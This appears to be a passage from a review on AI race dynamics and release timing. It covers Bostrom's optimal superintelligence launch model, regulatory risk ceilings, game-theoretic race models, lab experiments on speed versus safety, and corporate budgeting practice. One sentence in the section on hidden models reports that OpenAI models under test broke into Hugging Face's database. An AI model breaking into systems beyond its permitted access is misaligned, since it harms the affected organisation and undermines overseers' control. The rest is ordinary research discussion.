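In the release formula, delay costs only money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a case in which people die during the delay. He asks when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if the aim is to give people alive today the longest possible lives. They have about 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might kill everyone immediately, or it might cure ageing and extend their remaining lives to about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

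Launching later may be better still, because safety work reduces the risk over time. Under these assumptions, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400) and *k* is now the yearly speed of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this is about 19%. If it removes half, it is about 3.4%.

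As in the release formula, the best wait is longest when safety work reduces risk at a moderate rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a decision-maker who faces an initial risk of 50% should launch immediately if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, wait 9.4 years if it removes 10% a year, and wait 1.7 years if it removes 90% a year.

Discounting future life can make the best launch date later or earlier. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months without discounting. It rises to 2.6 years if future life counts for 3% less each year, because the extra centuries of life are then worth less. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately at the same discount rate.

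Bostrom thinks safety work will speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they run out of easy improvements. If so, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He considers 56 combinations of initial risk and safety progress, and a pause is worthwhile in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed phases of safety progress ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. These lengths therefore mostly reflect guesses about when progress will slow.

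Bostrom also added safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The decision-maker does not know the initial risk and revises their estimate of the risk after each result. In one case, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The decision-maker is better off with testing in both cases, because the pause is longer for systems that look dangerous and shorter for those that do not.

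A pause can also go wrong in ways that these calculations omit. Development may move to less careful companies or countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ends. Because of such complications, Bostrom does not claim that his results support any particular policy.

Bostrom's planner accepts high risks because it counts only people who are already alive. He notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile. A similar but simpler analysis by Binder, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept more risk. These results apply to a single launch that could save or kill everyone, so they are little help in deciding whether a company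 should test a routine upgrade for another month.

### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

A developer or regulator could limit the risk instead of choosing a release date, and let development take as long as that requires. But a rival may overtake a developer that waits too long. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe must stay below roughly 1% a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

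Without any safety research, the final AI system in this scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. In Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory uses all its compute for safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12 months, so it can last at most 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as in the central estimate. If it is only half as productive, no schedule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

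Gan proposes that a laboratory use all its compute for safety at first, then follow the same development path it would have followed at full speed. This is possible because total compute quadruples every year. A laboratory that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its compute for research that would have needed half of it a year earlier, and it can use the rest for safety work.

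This schedule requires at most 21% more productivity from safety research than the least demanding schedule does. At that level of productivity, it reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. However, customers receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the five-year value of their services. If safety research is as productive as the central estimate, the laboratory can keep both promises with 7.5 months of initial safety work, which reduces the five-year value by 4.1%.

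These figures rest on the same AI Futures Project judgments as Gan's work on dividing compute, so a regulator could make both promises and later find that it cannot keep them. It could instead require a fixed share of compute for each use. That would make development dates predictable, but the risk would depend on how well safety research works.

### A race in which each team chooses once

Gan models a rival only as a deadline. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), instead models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses once how much care to take, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of care.

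A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team would find losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the payoff of 0 makes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and takes a level of care *s*. The runner-up can win by taking slightly less care than *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader takes no more care than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a care level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. With an enmity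 of 1, it is 80%. The leader can take full care only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are random between 0 and 1, the average probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. As the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* notes, the danger from extra teams and enmity is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill.

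*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms also choose once. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect a net loss if they succeed, and each might prefer that nobody raced.

### A race in which firms can respond

Real developers can speed up or slow down when a rival does. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

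At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that current safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, a disaster may happen at any time, with a hazard rate that depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, racing makes a firm's own profit grow at rate *α* and reduces its rival's profit growth by *β*, which is smaller than *α*.

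Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold advance together at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let the rival and the threshold catch up. But if safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

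Suppose *α* is 30% a year, *β* is 20% and the threshold moves at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Racing together adds five percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off pacing if the hazard rate above the threshold is more than 5% a year. But a firm whose rival will race anyway gives up 15 percentage points of growth by pacing, so it has reason to slow down alone only if the hazard rate is above 15% a year.

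These two rates divide the possibilities into three regions. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.

| Hazard rate | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing; the firms cannot sustain pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 15% a year | Pacing; constant racing is not an equilibrium |

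If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a hazard rate of 10% and a discount rate of 12% a year, each firm's expected profits are worth about 71% more if both pace than if both race. But if each expects the other to race regardless, both race, and the probability of a disaster within five years is 39%. The firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever as soon as the other starts racing.

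A higher discount rate makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard rises with distance, because much of the danger in a long race comes later, and impatient firms care less about later danger. Investors who demand a higher return could therefore weaken restraint. If the hazard is the same at every distance, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, since the firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, firms may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

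### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Developers often have internal models that are more capable than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. In their model, a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

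If the hazard rate is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag is, and if it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the lag is. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. In the example above, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 17 months with a constant hazard rate of 6% and nearly eight years with a rate of 10%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it.

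This analysis probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden model poses no risk until it is deployed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's database in July 2026 were still being tested.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that teams face a greater risk of disaster when they know more about one another's capabilities. The conclusions differ because each team in their model chooses only once, so a runner-up that knows the race is close has a reason to cut its precautions. When firms can respond repeatedly, each can reward the other's restraint and punish a lapse, but only if it can see what the other is doing. Repeated choices seem closer to how AI companies behave, although people in a real race may not follow either model's equilibrium.

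### What the decision-makers must know

All of these models leave out part of the problem real developers face, because they assume some knowledge of how safe an AI system is.

| Model | Who decides | Assumed knowledge about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Release formula | One developer | The initial probability and size of the harm, and how quickly testing reduces the risk |
| Bostrom, without tests | A planner for everyone alive | The initial risk and the future rate of safety progress |
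| Bostrom, with tests | The same planner | The odds of seven possible initial risks, the rate of progress and how often tests fail |
| Gan | A regulator | The current hazard, and the lowest plausible productivity of safety research |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Competing teams | The exact probability of disaster at every level of care |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | The position and speed of the safety threshold, and the hazard above it |

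The assumption matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because pacing requires both firms to agree on the threshold. If one firm believes its safety methods can handle a more capable AI system and its rival disagrees, the first firm may think it is pacing while the rival thinks the first firm is racing. If the rival then carries out its threat, the two could end up in a race that neither wanted. The model also assumes that neither firm can move the threshold by doing more safety research, so it cannot show whether rivals would invest enough in that research.

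Some rules require regulators to know less. Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo showed that when a regulator does not know how it will learn about a technology's dangers, a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives gives the best worst-case guarantee. Someone still has to decide which evidence should change the limit.

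## Experiments in which people choose between speed and safety

In the race models, teams and firms work out their best strategy and follow it. Real people may not, so researchers have put volunteers into simplified races with money at stake and recorded their choices. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) most resembles AI development.

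### The race

Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A player moved forward one step for choosing Safe and 1.5 steps for choosing Unsafe. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two shared the prize if they tied. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

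Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in every round, whatever the other player chose. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

Only a player who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players could see their own and their rival's risk, position and last choice.

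Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. The two higher maximums created a dilemma because a pair did better by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe, but either player could beat a rival who always chose Safe by taking one Unsafe step, which added little risk.

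### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels (*p* = 0.84). To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict Unsafe play (*p* = 0.15).

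The researchers added the 10% version after seeing these results, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other versions is barely significant (*p* = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons) and is not significant in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference, but the table of averages is clear.) The three versions ran on different dates and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

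### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in exploratory analyses, without having registered hypotheses in advance. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. A positive coefficient means that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe. A coefficient of 0.6, for example, would raise the probability of that choice from 50% to about 65%.

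| Predictor of choosing Unsafe | Fullest exploratory regression | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (*p* < 0.1) | Not included |
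| Chose a riskier gamble | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.045 (*p* = 0.148) |

The rival's last move is the strongest predictor in the exploratory regressions. In a simpler regression without interactions between the predictors, its coefficient is 0.863 (*p* < 0.001), which would raise a probability of 50% to about 70%.

The preregistered regression gives weaker support for copying. It accounts for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, which cuts the coefficient on the rival's move by more than half and leaves it just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between aggressive and cautious pairs. But the players were paired at random, and copying in the early rounds could itself have made some pairs more aggressive.

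The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is not statistically significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). If the player has just chosen Unsafe, the published interaction terms reverse the sign, so a player who is further ahead is slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe again. Winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster.

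In the simplest regression, people who started with Unsafe chose it more often later (0.291, *p* < 0.05). This effect is only marginally significant once the regression includes the rival's moves and the race position. Even the fullest regression leaves most of the variation between rounds unexplained.

### A model fitted afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies. "Always Safe" and "Always Unsafe" players ignore the rival's moves. A "Conditionally Safe" player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. A "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" player does the same but starts with Unsafe.

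In the model, players sometimes compare their earnings with someone else's and switch strategy. A player using strategy *B* adopts strategy *A* with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*f*_A − *f*_B)))

where *f*_A and *f*_B are the expected earnings of the two strategies and *β* measures how strongly players respond to the difference. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random.

When *β* is 2, players almost always switch to whichever strategy earns more. Always Unsafe then dominates at maximum risks below about 20%. The copying strategy that starts with Unsafe dominates between 20% and 60%, and the one that starts with Safe dominates above 60%. The last change happens because a player who loses the race avoids the setback. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind and can expect about 17 points. Choosing Unsafe from the start would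 earn 27 points at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 7 at 90%.

With this *β*, however, Unsafe play should almost disappear at the highest risk, yet real players chose it more than half the time. The model fits best when *β* is 0.01. At that value, a player who could gain 10 points by switching does so with a probability of only 52.5%. The model therefore matches the averages largely because its players respond only weakly to their earnings. The fit is also not independent evidence of copying, because Fernández Domingos and Han chose the two copying strategies after seeing the data.

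### How far the race resembles AI development

The experiment offers some support for the idea that peer practice explains safety decisions, since players seem to have responded more to their rivals than to the stated risk. It cannot show that competition made them less careful, because every participant had a rival. Each earlier move in a race also depends on everything both players did before it, so the coefficients do not isolate the effect of one move on the next, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge.

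The participants also faced very different stakes from an AI executive, who answers to investors, customers and a board. They were online volunteers with an average age of 28 who could earn a bonus of at most £5. They knew their exact probability of a setback, which no frontier developer knows. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a developer that falls behind in a real race can still suffer from a disaster that its rival causes.

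*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which participants act as government leaders and technology executives, represents some of these features more realistically. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that its companies generally end up racing, and that they often stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. These findings are observations from game sessions, not results of a controlled experiment.

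Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policymakers reduce competitive pressure, for example through monitoring or credible commitments to safe development, but they did not test any such measure. Teesside University, where Han works, describes a project that would use similar experiments to study penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements.

### When players do not know the odds

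A developer that tests a model before release spends resources to learn about an unknown risk. Several experiments reproduce this choice more closely than the AI race does, although they do not mention AI.

In *Rivals in the dark*, Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues introduced a game in which two players explore the same two options by drawing sample payoffs from each. The first player to stop exploring picks an option, and the other gets the remaining one. The median player drew 18 samples when playing alone but only one when facing a rival.

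One sample may be enough if each option pays a similar amount every time, but it will usually miss a rare, extreme outcome. Frey therefore repeated the game with 277 people in *Decisions from experience* (2020) and varied how misleading a small sample would be. In the misleading versions, rare outcomes determined which option was better on average. Players drew about 14 samples when alone and about 4 against a rival, and they didn't draw noticeably more in either case when rare outcomes mattered.

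| How misleading small samples were | Better option chosen, alone | Better option chosen, with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Not misleading | 90% | 83% |
| Moderately | 89% | 74% |
| Extremely | 74% | 62% |

Frey also estimated how many samples were worth the time they took. Drawing samples was slower in the competitive version, and most players in that version stopped at about the right point by that estimate. A short search can be efficient for the person doing it even though it leads to worse choices. Similarly, a developer under pressure might have good commercial reasons to stop testing before the tests are likely to find a rare failure.

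In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), 260 students uncovered tiles on 25-tile grids and guessed whether most were yellow or blue, gaining a point for a correct guess and losing one for a wrong guess. In the competitive version, a student scored nothing if a rival had already guessed correctly. Students in this version uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their accuracy was about seven percentage points lower. The study also tested whether competition makes people work harder, which would let them gather the same evidence in less time. When students had to solve arithmetic problems to uncover tiles, there was no evidence that competition made them solve the problems faster.

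Tiokhin and Derex registered their predictions about evidence and accuracy in advance and included a group without competition, so their experiment is stronger evidence than the AI race experiment that competition can reduce care. However, the rival was a recording of an earlier participant who had played without competition, so the two could not respond to each other. Tiokhin and Derex's calculations also show that the best response to a rival who guesses after uncovering a few tiles is to uncover many, because such a rival is often wrong.

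### Whether seeing rivals makes people less careful

*Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reports an experiment in which the effect of competition depended on what people knew about their peers. Participants chose how many of 15 hidden cards to turn over before predicting whether most of the 15 were red or green. Without information about others, people whose pay depended on beating their peers gathered more evidence than people paid only for their own results. When participants could see their peers' strategies and scores, the competitive group gathered less. Yet Brookins and colleagues found no sign that people imitated their peers or that strategies within a group became more alike.

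Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) found a strong peer effect in a risk-taking tournament. Players took more risk after seeing the previous round's winner do so, and significantly less when the experimenters stopped showing the winners' decisions. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of players used the optimal strategy at first, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on.

These results complicate the case for transparency between developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress find it easier to hold back. But those firms face a shared disaster and can punish a rival for racing, whereas the players in these two experiments competed for individual rewards. Competition also does not always encourage risk. Filippin and Gioia found that it did not significantly change how much risk people took afterwards, and that men became more cautious after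 losing a tournament.

### A shared disaster at an unknown threshold

Climate researchers have studied groups that must act together to avoid a disaster. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people $40 each and divided them into groups of six. Over ten rounds, each person could contribute to a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

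Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $240. The informed groups contributed only modestly more on average ($119, compared with $101), but 90% of them reached $120, compared with 30% of the uninformed groups (*p* = 0.02).

The uninformed groups may have acted sensibly. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that contributing about $107 would have maximised the group's joint expected earnings, since reaching $240 would have cost them everything they had. Not knowing where the danger begins can therefore lead even a fairly cooperative group to accept a substantial risk.

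Better information seemed to help only if it was precise. Halfway through the game, some groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70% of them reached $120, compared with 30% of groups that had no warning. With only ten groups in each version, this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). Among groups given a wider range of $84 to $156, 40% reached $120. Even with the narrow range, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each person just $22.

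According to Hurlstone and colleagues, Barrett and Dannenberg had earlier found a similar pattern in a single-round game. Eight in ten groups avoided disaster when they knew that the threshold was 150. Four in ten did when it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and none did when the range was 140 to 160.

Participants in these experiments knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely, but AI developers know neither. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments that also withheld the probabilities. In some of them, groups did worse than when they knew the probabilities, and in others there was no significant difference.

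## How firms in other industries set budgets and launch dates they cannot check

Long before anyone developed AI, companies made choices they could not check. A bank cannot find out how many break-ins its computer-security budget prevented, and a drug company cannot know what another $100 million of research would have discovered. These companies make such choices every year with large sums at stake, unlike volunteers in an experiment, and some of their records go back decades.

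### Choosing without knowing the best option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people facing a complex choice decide what would be good enough, look at options one after another and take the first that qualifies. He later called this satisficing. Economists had traditionally assumed that a decision-maker compares all the options and picks the best, but Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complex.

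Suppose a bank's security chief wants to fix critical software flaws within 30 days and pass the annual audit. An $8 million plan would achieve both, but a $6 million plan would be too slow. A satisficing security chief asks for $8 million without working out whether spending another $2 million would prevent more than $2 million in additional losses. The 30-day target can also change. The bank may aim for 20 days next year if it meets the target easily, or settle for 45 if it can't find a plan it can afford.

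One of Simon's examples, a person selling a house, shows how much a seller would have to know to do better than this. The best rule is to accept any offer higher than what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the last day the seller takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day any offer above $15,000 is worth taking. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth $16,250 on average, and the seller should accept no less than that on the first.

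A seller who does not know the range of offers cannot do this calculation. Simon thought such a seller would instead start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in. A developer would be doing much the same if it tested a model until the results looked good enough, and lowered that standard as the wait grew longer.

Richard Cyert and James March applied this way of thinking to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). As Harris (2013) summarises their theory, a company's targets depend on its previous targets, its past results and the results of comparable firms. A bank, for example, might give these weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. If it aimed for at most 10 serious security incidents last year and had 16, while comparable banks averaged 12, its new target would be 12.2. If everyone's results stayed the same, the target would gradually rise to 14.4, although nobody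 had asked how many incidents would be worth paying to prevent.

In practice the bank would probably also try to improve, because managers in this theory look for changes when results fall short of the target. They look much less when results meet it, so a budget may stay flat for years and then jump after a bad year. This is incident response, but with a standard that past experience and other companies helped set.

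Both theories are hard to test because almost any budget is satisfactory by some standard. Researchers would need to know a firm's standard beforehand, but *Aspiration Adaptation* points out that they usually infer it from the firm's past performance and other firms' results instead of observing it.

Imitation plays a larger part in *The iron cage revisited* (2000, a reprint of a 1983 article), in which the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. Banks, for example, may have similar security budgets because a regulator requires them all to spend money on the same protections, because their security chiefs learned the same standards in training, or because a small bank that has no idea what to spend copies a large one that devotes 10% of its technology budget to security. Only in the last case would the small bank change its spending because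 the large one did.

Copying other firms also protects the manager who makes the decision. *How Corporate Governance Affects Mimicking Peers' Financial Decisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) sets out the argument that weakly supervised managers can avoid both scrutiny and the work of finding the best policy by doing what their industry does.

### The rates companies use to judge investments

Cost-of-capital reasoning requires a company to estimate what its money costs and act on the estimate. Most finance chiefs say they do something like this. Graham and Harvey's *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?* (2002) summarises a survey of 392 finance chiefs, first published in 2001. About 75% said they always or almost always calculated a project's net present value, which is its expected income, discounted to today's value at the return investors require, minus its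 cost.

But 57% of the finance chiefs also regularly used the payback period, the time a project takes to earn back its cost. This measure leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Nearly 60% would use one company-wide rate to judge a new project, even though projects differ in risk. When making borrowing decisions, finance chiefs relied more on informal rules, such as keeping a certain credit rating. Only about 9% of the companies replied, and Graham and Harvey could not check whether the finance chiefs acted as they said.

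Gormsen and Huber's team read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' conference calls with investors between 2002 and 2021 for *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025). They recorded any estimate managers gave of their company's cost of capital, and any discount rate, or hurdle rate, meaning the lowest return the company would accept on a new project. For example, the software company Intuit estimated its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% in 2014 but required a 15% return from its projects.

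The dataset covers about 2,500 large companies in 20 countries. Their average cost of capital was 8.4%, and their average hurdle rate was 15.7%. Part of this gap exists because many companies raise the hurdle rate to cover head-office costs that they leave out of a project's forecast. A smaller gap remains among companies that include those costs.

If a delayed release ties up $10 billion for six weeks, the delay costs about $181 million at the average hurdle rate, compared with $98 million at the yield on Anthropic's junior debt. A company that used the hurdle rate would therefore have a stronger reason to release early.

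Hurdle rates also change slowly. Gormsen and Huber found that, on average, a company's hurdle rate did not move with its estimated cost of capital within two years. Over three to four years, a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital went with a rise of only 0.25 points in the hurdle rate. The two moved almost one for one only over more than ten years. In a survey by Graham that Gormsen and Huber cite, 41% of US companies had made no change of one percentage point or more to their hurdle rate in the previous ten years.

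Many managers defended a stable hurdle rate as a way to keep a company from expanding carelessly, but it also led them to forgo investment. When the gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital widened by one percentage point, the investment rate fell by 0.8 points over the following year. Companies with little market power, which cannot turn down profitable projects for long, had not widened the gap much since 2002.

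These figures come from the roughly 3% of calls in which managers gave a usable rate, so they may not describe companies that never mention one. *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), from AFP, a professional association for finance staff, reports that most organisations in its survey still use their calculated cost of capital as the baseline hurdle rate, while others add a buffer for uncertainty.

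A company that leaves its hurdle rate unchanged for years is in effect using a fixed standard, even if it first derived the rate from its cost of capital. If AI developers set their hurdle rates the same way, higher borrowing costs would not lead them to shorten safety tests until several years later. The lack of a quick response would therefore not prove that they ignore the cost of delay.

### Telling imitation from shared conditions

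If two banks raise their security budgets in the same year, one may have copied the other, or both may have reacted to a new kind of attack. In *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, Leary and Roberts (2014) separated these two explanations for decisions about debt, using records of 9,126 US companies from 1965 to 2008.

Researchers isolated the part of each company's share-price movements that was specific to it, such as the effect of winning a lawsuit. A company whose shares rise for such a reason tends to sell more shares and rely less on debt. If its rivals then reduce their debt too, even though nothing has happened to their own businesses, they are probably responding to the first company.

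When the average debt ratio of a company's peers rose by one standard deviation, the company's own ratio rose by about ten percentage points, a larger effect than that of any other factor in the model. Companies reacted to a rival's good or bad fortune only when the rival also changed its borrowing, which suggests that they were copying the decision. To rule out hidden industry-wide causes, Leary and Roberts repeated the test using share-price shocks to the rivals' customers in other industries and again found an effect.

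Smaller and less profitable companies copied the leaders in their industry, but the leaders did not copy them. The followers may have thought the leaders knew more. Their managers may also have feared for their reputations, since a mistake does less damage to a manager's reputation when everyone else made it too.

Copying can magnify an initial change, because each company responds to the others' responses. Leary and Roberts estimate that this adds 8% to the effect of a change in an industry of 26 companies, 25% in an industry of eight and 71% in an industry of three. The estimate for three companies would be the most relevant to frontier AI, but it is so imprecise that the data are also compatible with no magnification.

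Gomes, Gopalan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Analyst Coverage Networks and Corporate Financial Policies*. Each company shares some financial analysts with one set of companies and some with another. The researchers used these partly overlapping networks to separate a company's response to its peers' choices from its response to their circumstances. They found that companies do respond to their peers' choices, and that analysts help spread those choices from one company to another.

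Companies do not imitate their rivals in everything, however. Leary and Roberts found that dividends, investment and research spending mostly did not respond to rivals' share-price shocks. Safety work at an AI developer has more in common with research than with borrowing, so the evidence that companies copy each other's borrowing may not apply to safety budgets.

### Research budgets

Later work on research spending reached a different conclusion. *Do peer firms influence innovation?* (Machokoto, Gyimah and Ntim, 2021) studied 4,545 US companies from 1968 to 2018. It adapted Leary and Roberts' method to estimate how a company responds to its rivals' research spending. The earlier test had measured only the response to rivals' share prices. A one-standard-deviation rise in rivals' spending led a company to increase its own by about 4%.

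Companies responded more strongly to rivals in more competitive markets. Followers again responded more than leaders, but here leaders also responded to followers, perhaps because a company that ignores a smaller rival's research can lose its lead. Companies that copied more closely went on to have more patents and a higher market value. Copying may be a reasonable way to choose a budget when the best one is unknown, at least where good results eventually show up in patents and profits. But an AI developer that copies a rival's safety budget can't use patents and profits to check whether it chose well.

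Many companies also tie research spending to sales. A company that budgets 10% of sales for research spends $100 million when its sales are $1 billion and $200 million when they double, whether or not it has twice as many promising projects. Alex Coad and Rekha Rao's *Firm growth and R&D expenditure* (2010) found that research spending tended to rise after sales and employment had grown, as if companies were aiming to keep it in a roughly constant ratio to both. Growth in profits made little difference. Companies were also less willing to cut research when they shrank than to expand it when they grew.

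Many separate decisions could add up to a stable ratio, so a stable ratio does not prove that a company has a rule. A ratio is also weak evidence about results. Machokoto and colleagues cite Cisco, a network equipment maker, which cut its research spending by $1.5 billion between 2002 and 2004 and still produced many patents because it moved from risky new ideas to cheaper and safer ones.

### What security chiefs rely on

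Computer security is probably the closest counterpart to AI safety in other industries. It brings in no income, attackers keep adapting, and a year without a breach may be the result of good protection or luck. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them heads of information security at large organisations, about how they decide what to spend.

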